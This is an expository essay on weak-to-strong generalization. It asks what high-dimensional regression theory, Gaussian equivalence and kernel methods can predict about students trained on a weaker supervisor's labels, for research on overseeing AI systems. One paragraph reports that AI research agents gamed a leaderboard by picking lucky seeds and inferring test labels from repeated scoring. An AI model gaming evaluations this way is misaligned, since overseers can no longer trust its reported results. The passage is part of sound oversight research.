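# What high-dimensional asymptotic theory can and cannot tell alignment researchers

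## Weak supervision as a regression problem in high dimensions

Many everyday alignment methods train a model on labels from people or other models that mark answers as good or bad. Weak supervision is training on labels that contain mistakes. Alignment researchers worry most about the case where the labeller is less capable than the model that learns from it. High-dimensional asymptotic theory, which comes from statistics and the study of large random matrices, gives exact formulas for the prediction error of simple models when the number of training examples and the number of measurements per example are both large. Since 2024, several groups have used it to work out what a model learns from a weaker one.

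An overseer would want such a theory to forecast how accurate a model will be when some of its training labels are wrong. Suppose reviewers label a hundred thousand code changes as safe or dangerous and get one in five wrong. Will a strong model trained on those labels also be wrong one time in five, or will it do better, and by how much? If the reviewers can't reliably tell safe code from dangerous code, they can't check the finished model either, so an answer in advance would be very useful.

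### Small models in the supervisor's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the question into an experiment. They worked at OpenAI, and their concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chat assistants. Human evaluators compare answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant then trains to score well with the reward model. All of this needs evaluators who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to study, so Burns and colleagues put a small language model where the human would be. For each task they took three steps:

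1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (that is, trained it further) on true labels, then had it label fresh examples. This model is the teacher.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels alone. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best one could expect of the student.

A student that makes fewer errors than its teacher shows weak-to-strong generalization. To measure how much, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

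PGR = (student − teacher) / (strong ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test set. If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 public language datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other topics, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even from tiny teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model has to produce the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and rose above 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. For a given teacher, however, it fell as the student grew. Results were worst for reward modelling on ChatGPT preference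 data, the task closest to alignment practice, where PGR was about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, by amounts that varied a lot. Part of the shortfall came from imitating the teachers' errors. On the reward-modelling task, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true labels rose, peaked and began to fall before training had gone through the data even once. The student was therefore learning the teacher's systematic errors, not memorising individual examples. Burns and colleagues measured the effect by using early stopping (ending training before the student fits its labels fully) and choosing the best moment as judged by true labels. That added about 5 percentage points of PGR on reward modelling. On the language tasks it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 compared with choosing the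 stopping point by the weak labels. No overseer could use this method, since it needs the missing true labels, but it shows how much early stopping can help when the timing is right.

Two other remedies need no true labels. One is an auxiliary confidence loss, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, including those that contradict the teacher. It raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. The other is bootstrapping, in which the teacher labels data for a somewhat larger model, which labels data for a larger one, and so on up to the student. With two intermediate models, bootstrapping helped considerably in chess, little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

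Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways their analogy might make the method look better than it is. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, mistakes included, which would make human errors easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were for these students. The pretraining text also contained human-level answers to many of the test tasks, so the students may only have had to recall them. The paper's list of open problems includes two that call for a theory, namely whether one can estimate a student's error without any labels and whether one can extrapolate it across many orders of magnitude of scale.

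### What later experiments found

Later work has confirmed the basic effect on open models but made the numbers harder to interpret. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the design with 12 pairs of open-weight models on 15 of the language tasks. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, since a small model fine-tuned for a task and a large model without that fine-tuning can be right about different examples.

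Pretraining also affects whether a student outperforms its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used snapshots from the whole pretraining run of two language models, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, as students on preference data. They froze each network and trained only a linear output layer. Roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat the teacher. Later ones did, and their performance improved for a while before levelling off. In one setting, how well a linear classifier could perform the task using the frozen network's features accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's final score.

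Filtering the weak labels can close most of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each label was correct, then kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. This requires some true labels, though they can come from a different benchmark. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 teacher that scored 43.1% on multiple-choice questions, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels and 81.2% after training on true labels. But the student already scored 73.8% before fine-tuning. The paper measures progress from that starting score, and by this measure the unfiltered labels recovered only 12% of the possible improvement. The PGR formula gives 0.83 for the student trained on unfiltered labels and 0.81 for the same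 student before fine-tuning, so a high PGR can mostly reflect what the student could already do.

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A team of nine AI agents reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this by picking lucky random seeds and inferring some test labels from the scores, so 0.97 probably overstates their performance. The agents' best method carried over to mathematics and coding data. Another of their methods, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, gained half a point, which is within the noise.

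PGR has ranged from about 0 to nearly 1, depending on the task, the pair of models and the training recipe. Without an explanation for this variation, an overseer can't predict the PGR for a new setup.

### The same problem with fixed features

Nobody can exactly compute the outcome of fine-tuning a large language model, so theorists study a simplified version that keeps the two stages and omits most of the rest.

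Each input is represented by *p* numbers, its features, which can be thought of as the activations of a pretrained network just before its output layer. The features are fixed, and the teacher and student each predict by taking a weighted sum of them, so each model learns only its *p* weights, the linear head. A true label is the weighted sum with the correct weights β, plus random noise of variance σ². The teacher fits its weights to true labels, then labels *n* fresh inputs, and the student fits its weights to those labels. Each model is scored by its excess error, the average squared difference between its predictions and the noise-free truth on new inputs. In the units used here, always predicting zero has an error of 1, called the null error.

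When *n* is larger than *p*, ordinary least squares picks out a single best list of weights. When *n* is smaller, infinitely many lists fit the training labels perfectly, and something has to choose among them. Ridge regression chooses by adding a penalty on the size of the weights. It minimises

(average squared error on the training labels) + *r* × (sum of squared weights)

for some penalty strength *r*. As *r* shrinks to zero, the solution approaches minimum-norm interpolation, which fits every training label exactly and, among all the weights that do so, takes the list with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent on squared error ends at the same place if it starts from zero weights and runs until it has fitted everything, and this is one reason theorists care about it.

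The models differ in what makes the teacher weak. In the two-stage regression in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024), a weak teacher has access to only some of the student's features. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses random-feature models, which are two-layer networks with random, frozen first-layer weights, so training changes only the second layer. The teacher has far fewer first-layer units than the student. In the simplest case in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), both models have the same features, and the teacher is weak because of a badly chosen ridge penalty.

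When the features are fixed, ridge regression's predictions are a linear function of the labels. The student's predictions are therefore the sum of what it would predict after training on the true labels and what it would predict after training on the teacher's mistakes alone. Any part of the mistakes that the student can't represent has no effect on its predictions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives two hypothetical cases in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the teachers' large errors lie in a direction the student can represent. The paper's argument applies to ridge regression and to gradient descent with a preset stopping time, but not to fine-tuning that changes the features or to a penalty retuned for each new set of labels.

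### Why a random error becomes predictable

The training inputs are a random sample, so the student's error is random too. Classical statistics removes this randomness by holding *p* fixed and letting *n* grow, but in that limit a correctly specified model's excess error also goes to zero. The proportional regime lets *n* and *p* grow together at a fixed ratio. The amount of data per weight then stays fixed, and the student's error converges to a nonrandom value that is not zero.

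In a simple case, the features are independent with equal variance, the labels are true and noise-free, and there are half as many examples as features. The minimum-norm weights are then the projection of the correct weights β onto the subspace that the training inputs span. The error is the squared length of the remainder, which on average is half the squared length of β. Across samples, the standard deviation of this fraction is 0.29 with 4 features, 0.11 with 40, 0.035 with 400, and 0.0035 with 40,000. It shrinks because each direction in feature space contributes a small amount of random variation, which averages out over thousands of directions. Features with unequal variances require more advanced tools from random matrix theory, but the reason is the same.

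Ildiz and colleagues prove a version of this for the two-stage problem. Given the teacher's weights, the student's error is close to a non-random value called its deterministic equivalent. The probability that the error differs from that value by more than ε is at most C·p·exp(−pε⁴/C), where the constant C depends on bounds for the noise, the feature variances and the ratio p/n. The theorem leaves C unspecified, so it can't be used to guarantee accuracy at any particular *p*. The simulations are more encouraging. Ildiz and colleagues get a close match with 500 features, and Moniri and Hassani find that their limiting formulas remain accurate at moderate sizes.

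### The error formula

For a single stage of training, with fewer examples than features and minimum-norm interpolation, the deterministic value takes a few lines to compute. Let λᵢ be the variance of the features along their *i*-th principal direction and βᵢ the correct weight along that direction. The full list of λᵢ is the covariance spectrum. Ildiz and colleagues give this recipe.

1. Find the number τ that solves n = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + τ).
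2. For each direction, compute ζᵢ = τ / (λᵢ + τ).
3. Compute Ω = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − ζᵢ)² and B = Σᵢ λᵢ ζᵢ² βᵢ².
4. The excess error is (σ²Ω + B) / (1 − Ω).

The quantity 1 − ζᵢ is the share of direction *i* that the model learns. By step 1 these shares add up to *n*, so each example adds one direction's worth of learning, and the spectrum determines how that learning is distributed. The model learns directions with variance well above τ almost completely and those with variance well below τ hardly at all. In effect, τ is an implicit ridge penalty that arises only because the minimum-norm rule selects small weights. B is the signal the model misses.

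The division by 1 − Ω looks odd until one sees where it comes from. Write E for the excess error. The fixed-point equation behind the formula amounts to

E = B + Ω(σ² + E).

A model that fits every training label exactly must also fit what it can't explain, including the label noise σ² and the signal it has failed to capture, which acts as additional noise. A fraction Ω of both becomes error on new inputs. The error E therefore depends partly on itself, and solving for it gives step 4. E diverges as Ω approaches 1.

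### When more data makes things worse

Now put in numbers. Let there be *p* = 400 features, all of variance 1, with squared correct weights that add up to 1 and noise variance 0.1. Step 1 gives τ = p/n − 1. Every direction is learned to the same degree n/p, which is also the value of Ω, and B is (1 − n/p)². The formula collapses to

excess error = (1 − n/p) + σ² n / (p − n).

The first term is error from signal the model misses, and it shrinks steadily as examples are added. The second is error from fitting noise, and it becomes very large as *n* approaches *p*. The last column below uses Moniri and Hassani's formula for ridge regression with the best possible penalty, which for this problem is the noise variance times p/n.

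| Examples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 380 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 0.29 |

Going from 100 examples to 200 helps. The error bottoms out at about 0.53 near 274 examples and then climbs, and at 380 the model does almost twice as badly as one that always predicts zero. Past 400 examples ordinary least squares takes over and the error comes down again, to about 0.1 at 800. Double descent is the name for this pattern: the error falls, rises to a peak where the number of examples matches the number of weights, and falls a second time. At the peak there is barely one set of weights that fits the data, and it has to contort itself to reproduce the noise. With plenty of room on either side the contortion isn't needed. (For Gaussian features the exact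 average error at 380 examples is 2.05, so even this close to the peak the limiting formula is only about 5% off.)

An ordinary labelling project could land near the peak, since the output layer of Pythia-6.9B takes 4,096 features as input and such projects often collect a few thousand labels. The last column of the table shows that a well-chosen penalty removes the peak entirely, but choosing it requires knowing how noisy the labels are. The size of the peak also depends on the spectrum. If the variances fall off as a power law, λᵢ = i^(−α) with α above 1, and there are far more features than examples, Ildiz and colleagues show that Ω settles near (α − 1)/α instead of approaching 1. For α = 2, the fitted noise then adds roughly σ² to the error, however many examples there are. A peak as large as the one in the table requires features of nearly equal importance.

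### Adding the second stage

The same example shows what happens when labels come from a teacher. Let the teacher be the overfitted model with error 1.95, and let it label *n* fresh inputs for a minimum-norm student with the same 400 features. The student's weights are a projection of the teacher's weights, and a line of algebra gives

student's error = (n/p) × (teacher's error) + (1 − n/p) × 1,

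a weighted average of the teacher's error and the null error. With 200 inputs the student's error is about 1.48. That is weak-to-strong generalization: the student learned only from the teacher and does better. A student trained on 200 true labels would have an error of 0.60, so the PGR is (1.95 − 1.48)/(1.95 − 0.60), or about 0.35, which beats anything plain fine-tuning managed on ChatGPT's reward data. It is also a student that one could improve on by predicting zero every time. PGR measures position between two reference points and carries no information about whether either is any good.

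The student outperforms the teacher here because its own regularization towards small weights undoes some of the teacher's overfitting. With a better teacher, such as the ridge model with error 0.29, the same formula gives the student an error of about 0.65, much worse than the teacher's. Moniri and Hassani prove that in ridge regression with equal-variance features, if the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no choice of penalty lets the student outperform the teacher. A student can outperform its teacher in other ways, through features of unequal variance or well-timed stopping. In Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature networks, the student's advantage comes entirely from stopping early, because it has so many more units than the teacher that training to the end would make it reproduce the teacher exactly, with a PGR of zero.

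Adding more weak labels does not solve this problem. In the formula above, the student's error approaches the teacher's as *n* approaches *p*, whatever the true function is. In a different framework, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly shows that training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true function with enough data. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also suggest that weak supervision works better when the teacher is accurate, its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the student does not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

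### What the formulas take for granted

The most awkward assumption for an overseer concerns B. An overseer can estimate the variances λᵢ from unlabelled inputs, but B also depends on the correct weights βᵢ, and therefore on the true answers. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, teachers and students, in which a student outperforms its teacher in one world and underperforms it in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds. They also show that the missing information is limited, and that a modest number of true labels can supply it. The theory can therefore forecast an outcome for an overseer who has some trustworthy labels or is willing to assume something about the target.

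The remaining assumptions concern how far a language model resembles the regression problem at all.

| Usual assumption | What it means for a language model |
|---|---|
| Gaussian features | Real activations are not Gaussian. The formulas carry over if only the mean and covariance of the features matter (Gaussian equivalence), an assumption that Medvedev and colleagues rely on for one result and that others have checked in several settings. |
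| Linear head on fixed features | Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer. Moniri and Hassani cite evidence that the features often move little, but Burns and colleagues got 82% average accuracy from fine-tuning on true labels against 72% from a linear head. |
| Squared error | Language models usually train on cross-entropy, and testers usually count right answers. A prediction can be far off in squared error and still fall on the right side of a yes-or-no question. |
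| Same distribution in training and test | The student meets the same sort of input in use as in training. An overseer who can label only easy cases and needs the model for hard ones is outside the formulas. |
| Known spectrum and target | The variances can come from unlabelled text. The correct weights need true labels, or a guess about how the task lines up with the features. |

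## Replacing real features with Gaussian ones

A ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is far from Gaussian because it is exactly zero about half the time. The error formula still holds for ReLU features if replacing them with Gaussian features of the same mean and covariance leaves the limiting training and test errors unchanged. This condition is called Gaussian equivalence.

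### Splitting a nonlinear feature

Take a random-feature model whose input x has *d* independent standard Gaussian coordinates. A unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes σ(w·x), where σ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The number z = w·x is itself standard Gaussian, so one can fit the best straight line to σ(z) and call whatever is left the remainder:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + remainder

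Here μ₀ is the average of σ(z) and μ₁ is the average of zσ(z). The remainder averages zero, is uncorrelated with z, and has variance μ₂², which equals the average of σ(z)² minus μ₀² and μ₁². For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and μ₁ = 0.50. The average of σ(z)² is 0.5, so μ₂² ≈ 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 ≈ 0.091 and μ₂ ≈ 0.30.

Gaussian equivalence replaces each unit's remainder with fresh noise. Unit *j* becomes

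0.40 + 0.50 (wⱼ·x) + 0.30 gⱼ

where the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. This looks like cheating, since the true remainder is an exact function of wⱼ·x and has no randomness of its own. It works because *d* is large. Two random weight vectors in 200 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.07 in size. The linear parts of the two units are correlated to that degree. The remainders begin with a quadratic term, so their correlation goes with the square of the dot product and is only about 0.005. Nor can a student with a few hundred examples learn much from the remainders, because a quadratic function of 200 inputs has 20,100 second-order coefficients. Structure that the student has too little data to learn affects it much as noise would.

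The replacement also gives the covariance spectrum that the error formula needs. Leaving the constant aside, the covariance matrix is μ₁² times the matrix of dot products between weight vectors, plus μ₂² in every direction. With 200 inputs and 600 ReLU units, 400 directions have a variance of 0.09 and contain only the substitute noise. The other 200 have an average variance of about 0.84.

### What Hu and Lu proved

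Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the replacement is correct for random-feature models in the proportional regime. Their proof replaces real features with Gaussian ones, one training example at a time. A prediction is a weighted sum of many weakly dependent features, so if no single weight dominates, a central limit theorem implies that its distribution hardly changes. Each replacement therefore barely changes the minimum of the training objective, and the total change after all *n* replacements still vanishes. The error shrinks like 1/√p, up to logarithmic factors.

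The conditions are fairly narrow:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the label depends on a single direction of the input.
- The loss is convex and smooth. Squared and logistic loss qualify, but the hinge loss of support vector machines doesn't.
- The penalty on the weights is strictly positive, which rules out minimum-norm interpolation.
- The first-layer weights are random and independent of the data. (One large gradient step on that layer can be enough to break the equivalence.)
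- The activation function is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). That admits tanh and excludes ReLU.

The result for test error also requires the Gaussian model's training objective to have a well-behaved limit. Hu and Lu regard the oddness condition as a limitation of their proof and expect the result to hold for ReLU. They simulated ridge regression on ReLU features with 200 inputs and 600 examples, and the errors with real and Gaussian features were already very close.

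*Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi, 2023) extended the theorem to networks with many random layers and a trained output layer. The proof replaces one layer at a time, with new coefficients at each depth. It allows non-Gaussian inputs if different inputs are nearly orthogonal, but still requires an odd activation function. Neither theorem covers a pretrained network, whose weights depend on data and whose inputs are text or images.

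### Trained features and real images

For pretrained features the evidence is experimental. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, conjectured that equivalence holds for a wide class of data and features, including learned ones. For ridge regression, their prediction depends only on the covariance matrix of the features, the average squared label, and the average of label times feature. They estimated these from a complete dataset, solved the equations of the matching Gaussian model, and compared the resulting curve with the one from running ridge regression on random subsamples. They also tried logistic regression.

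| Data and task | Features | Method and score | Does the Gaussian forecast match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | Raw pixels; 1,953 random features; 1,953 features from a fixed wavelet-based map; a kernel | Ridge regression, squared error | Yes, including the double-descent peak |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, worn above or below the waist | Last hidden layer of a ReLU network (2,352 units) after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data | Ridge regression, squared error | Yes, at every stage of training |
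| Synthetic images resembling the CIFAR10 photographs, labelled by a neural network | Hidden layer of a second network at the same four stages | Logistic regression, wrong answers | Yes |
| Real CIFAR10 images in greyscale, animal or not | Raw pixels | Logistic regression, wrong answers | No |

The Fashion-MNIST result is the closest to the fixed-feature picture of fine-tuning, because its features came from training. Over 200 passes, the network compressed its 2,352 features until they spanned 380 directions, and the forecast tracked the change. But the network had trained on the full dataset, including the labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about images the network hadn't seen. Loureiro and colleagues show the agreement in plots and give no percentage for it. An overseer can learn from the plots that the formula gets the curve's shape and the peak's location right, but not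 how many points of error to allow for.

Squared error is forgiving for a simple reason. If a head with weights w makes predictions w·v from features v, its average squared error is

(average of y²) − 2w·(average of yv) + wᵀΩw

where y is the label and Ω is the covariance matrix of the features, centred to have mean zero. Nothing beyond second moments appears. The ridge weights do depend on the particular sample, but they do so through the sample's own covariances, and random matrix theory shows that the relevant properties of large sample covariance matrices are the same for many distributions.

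Counting wrong answers removes this protection. Loureiro and colleagues kept the same ridge weights on the odd-or-even task but scored the sign of each prediction instead of its squared error, and the forecast no longer matched the measured error. The share of predictions with the wrong sign depends on the whole distribution of the score w·v, and two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different shares below zero. On the real CIFAR10 images, the distribution of scores differed from the forecast most clearly in its tails. The forecast did match for the synthetic images, perhaps because the network that generated them starts from Gaussian noise, so that match is weaker evidence about photographs.

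Even with squared error, theory and experiment also disagreed when the training sample approached the size of the whole dataset. On a task with 7,000 images of eights and nines, the theory predicted that the error would fall to zero, but the real error levelled off. The prediction was too optimistic because the Gaussian model assumes that the labels follow an exact linear rule, which enough data would recover, and the labels of handwritten digits don't follow such a rule.

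### A few directions that carry the label

*The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) works out exactly when the classification forecast fails in one family of models. Each input is a linear combination of *p* independent factors. A small, fixed number are informative, meaning that each equals the class label (+1 or −1) times a signal strength, plus symmetric noise. The rest are pure noise. The Gaussian stand-in replaces each class with a Gaussian cloud that has the same mean and covariance.

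They proved that the stand-in gives the right training and test accuracy if and only if the noise in the informative factors is Gaussian. The shape of the other factors doesn't matter, because a classifier gives each of them a tiny weight and their weighted sum is Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The informative factors get large weights, and there are too few of them for the theorem to apply. If their noise isn't Gaussian, a classifier good enough to find them produces non-Gaussian scores.

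A classifier trained with squared loss on the real data is equivalent, in the limit, to one trained on the Gaussian stand-in, and both do equally well on any test set, but the Gaussian theory predicts the classifier's accuracy incorrectly. Squared loss therefore can't learn anything from the shape of the data beyond means and covariances, whereas logistic loss can. On Gaussian mixtures, squared loss with a well-chosen penalty is optimal. But logistic loss beat it in a simulation with 800 examples, 200 features and one informative factor with two-valued noise, so using the Gaussian theory to choose a loss function would have led to the wrong choice there.

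Mai and Liao tested the Gaussian replacement on Fashion-MNIST with 512 training images. For coats and sandals (classes 4 and 5), the two leading principal components had very lopsided distributions, and accuracy on the real images differed drastically from accuracy on the Gaussian stand-in. For dresses and sneakers (classes 3 and 7), the components looked roughly normal and the accuracies were much closer. How well the replacement works can therefore depend on which classes are used, even within one dataset.

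### Enough data to learn squares

The argument for treating remainders as noise relied on the student having too little data to learn quadratic structure. This no longer holds when the number of examples grows in proportion to *d*². Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied random-feature models in this regime, with the number of features also proportional to *d*². Their inputs are Gaussian, so any failure of Gaussian equivalence comes from the features and the task.

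Suppose the label signal is a centred square, s = (G² − 1)/√2, where G is the input's coordinate along one direction. With this much data the student learns part of it, and its prediction is approximately a multiple of s plus Gaussian noise. The signal s has a lopsided, chi-squared distribution and is determined by G. Its Gaussian replacement has the same mean and variance but is symmetric and independent of G. If the signal is instead a random quadratic polynomial spread over many directions, it is a sum of many small terms and close to Gaussian, so the equivalence still holds. Wen, Hu and colleagues simulated a one-direction target and a spread-out target for which the Gaussian theory predicts the same errors. The simulated errors matched the theory in every case for the spread-out target, but for the one-direction target they matched only when both training and testing used squared error.

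Calculations with simple versions of this failure and Mai and Liao's show that the Gaussian forecast can err in either direction in both. In the first two rows below, the score is √2 times the label, plus a noise term that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise. In the last two, the student must give the sign of s, and its prediction is s plus Gaussian noise. The forecast replaces the two-valued noise term in the first two rows, and s in the last two, with a Gaussian variable of the same mean and variance.

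| Source of the non-Gaussian shape | Standard deviation of the Gaussian noise | Forecast share of wrong answers | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued factor | 0.25 | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Two-valued factor | 1 | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Squared signal | 0.1 | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Squared signal | 0.5 | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The forecast overestimates the error when there is little noise and underestimates it when there is more, so an overseer can't use it as a safe upper limit.

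To fix the plain Gaussian model, Wen, Hu and colleagues propose a conditional Gaussian model. It keeps the few input directions that the label depends on, together with the squares and products of those coordinates, and replaces everything else with Gaussian variables. For *s* directions, the squares and products add s(s+1)/2 non-Gaussian features. The researchers proved that the model gives the right training and test errors, under assumptions that include a polynomial activation function and a penalty that doesn't vanish too fast. In simulations with 50 inputs, it also located the point at which a network has enough features to fit every training label, which the plain Gaussian model got wrong. To use the model, an overseer must know which directions the label depends on, and that is hard to find out without trustworthy labels.

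### Checking real activations

The most direct check is to repeat Loureiro and colleagues' comparison on the network being studied. An overseer with too few true labels can use the teacher's labels instead, since the student trains on those anyway.

1. Compute activations for a pool of inputs much larger than the planned training set, and have the teacher label the pool. Loureiro and colleagues found that forecasts degrade when the covariances come from too small a pool.
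2. Estimate the covariance matrix and the average of label times feature, and calculate the forecast error at several training-set sizes.
3. Train the linear head on random subsamples of those sizes and measure its actual error against the teacher's labels, using the score that matters in practice. If that is the share of wrong answers, a match in squared error is no reassurance.

This tests whether the Gaussian replacement works for predicting the teacher's labels, not how well the student will predict the truth, which could depend on other directions.

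If the forecast is wrong, a histogram of the head's scores within each class may show why. Skew, two humps or heavy tails mean that the first two moments don't fully describe the scores. It is also worth inspecting the leading principal components this way, as in Mai and Liao's test. A quick numerical check is to standardise a score to mean 0 and variance 1 and average its fourth power, which gives 3 for a Gaussian variable. A value far from 3 suggests that the score isn't Gaussian, but a value near 3 doesn't prove that it is.

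The amount of data also matters, and the quadratic regime may begin with much less of it than a layer's width suggests. Trained features can occupy far fewer directions than there are activations, as they did in the Fashion-MNIST network. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the width squared is nearly 17 million. But if 200 directions account for nearly all the variance, there are only about 20,000 quadratic terms to learn, and a labelling project of ordinary size could supply enough examples to start learning them. The theorem for random features doesn't determine exactly how much data this takes in a pretrained network, so the comparison should include the largest training set the overseer plans to use.

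## Predicting fine-tuning from a pretrained network's kernel

The calculations so far assume training changes only the output layer, but ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. If each weight changes only slightly, the network's output is still nearly linear in those changes. The theory of linear regression then applies again, with many more features.

### Linear regression on gradients

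Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, θ the weights after fine-tuning, and f(x; θ) the network's output on input x. A first-order expansion around the pretrained weights gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x)·(θ − θ₀)

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at θ₀. It lists how much the output would change per unit change in each weight. Since g(x) depends only on the input and the pretrained network, it works as a list of fixed features, and fine-tuning becomes a linear regression of y − f(x; θ₀) on g(x). The entries of g(x) that belong to the output layer are simply the last layer's activations, so training a linear head is the special case that ignores all the other entries.

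The expansion leaves out products of weight changes. Suppose the output is a·b·x with a = b = 1. If both weights rise by 1%, the output rises by 2.01%, and the linear formula gives 2%. If both weights double, the output quadruples, but the linear formula gives a tripling. Large networks can keep this error small because many tiny weight changes add up to a substantial change in output. Take 10,000 such pairs of weights, each weight +1 or −1 at random, and divide the sum by 100 to keep the output moderate. To raise the output by 1 at x = 1, each weight must change by only 0.005, and the omitted products add up to 1/40,000 of the starting output.

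A network has millions of gradient features, but the regression needs only their dot products between pairs of inputs:

K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

This function is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how strongly a training step on x′ moves the output on x. With *n* training examples and ridge penalty *r*, the predicted output after fine-tuning is

f(x; θ₀) + Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where c = (K + nrI)⁻¹(y − f₀).

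Here K is the *n*-by-*n* table of kernel values on the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and f₀ lists the pretrained network's outputs on those inputs.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, and proved that it stays constant throughout training in that setting. A pretrained network has finite width and starts fine-tuning from learned weights, so one has to measure whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, where the linear formula holds and the gradient features stay fixed.

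### Estimating test error from the training set

Loureiro and colleagues needed a complete dataset to estimate the covariances behind their forecasts. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used a formula from the 1970s that needs only the training sample. It is called generalized cross-validation, or GCV:

estimated test error = (training error) / s², where s = (1/n) Σᵢ r / (r + λ̂ᵢ)

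The λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel table divided by *n*. Each term in the sum is the share of one direction that the penalty stops the model from fitting, so *s* is the unfitted share of the whole sample. If the training error is 0.05 and *s* is 0.4, meaning the model has used 60% of its freedom to fit the sample, the estimated test error is 0.05/0.4², or about 0.31.

The formula is a shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation. In ridge regression, we can find the model's error on an omitted example without retraining, by dividing its training error on that example by 1 − h, where h measures how much the model's prediction on the example depends on the example's own label. GCV replaces each 1 − h with *s*, the average of 1 − h over all examples.

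The one-stage error formula requires the correct weights and the true feature variances. GCV needs neither, because the training labels contain enough information about both. Wei and colleagues proved that GCV and the formula agree for large samples if the sample covariances follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices. Their bound on the difference shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows, but it grows like 1/r as the penalty r shrinks, so the theorem guarantees little for very small penalties.

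Wei and colleagues tested ResNets with 18 to 101 layers on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and datasets of 102 flower species and 101 dishes. The Fashion-MNIST network had random weights, and the others were pretrained on ImageNet. For each pair of network and dataset, they ran kernel regression with many training-set sizes and penalties and compared its measured error with the estimate. More than 90% of the estimates were off by at most 0.09, in both absolute and relative terms. The estimates stayed accurate even where training error was far below test error.

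Older approaches did much worse on the same regressions.

| Estimate | Correlation with measured error, across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| GCV | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Feature variances only | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| Length of the weight vector divided by √n | −0.79 to −0.48 |

The last row has the wrong sign because the length of the weight vector grew faster than √n in these regressions. Many classical bounds on test error grow with that length divided by √n, so they rose as the real error fell. The estimate from feature variances alone failed because it assumes that the correct weights favour no particular direction. It did badly even though Wei and colleagues fitted its two free parameters to the measured errors.

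Real tasks favour particular directions, and pretraining strengthens this. The pretrained kernels spread their variance over more directions than random ones, which by itself makes learning harder. But the true answers lay much more along the high-variance directions, and this outweighed the greater spread. Going by the measured trends on CIFAR-100, ten times as much data cuts the regression's error by about 25% with a pretrained network and about 3% with a random one.

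### The regression is not the fine-tuned network

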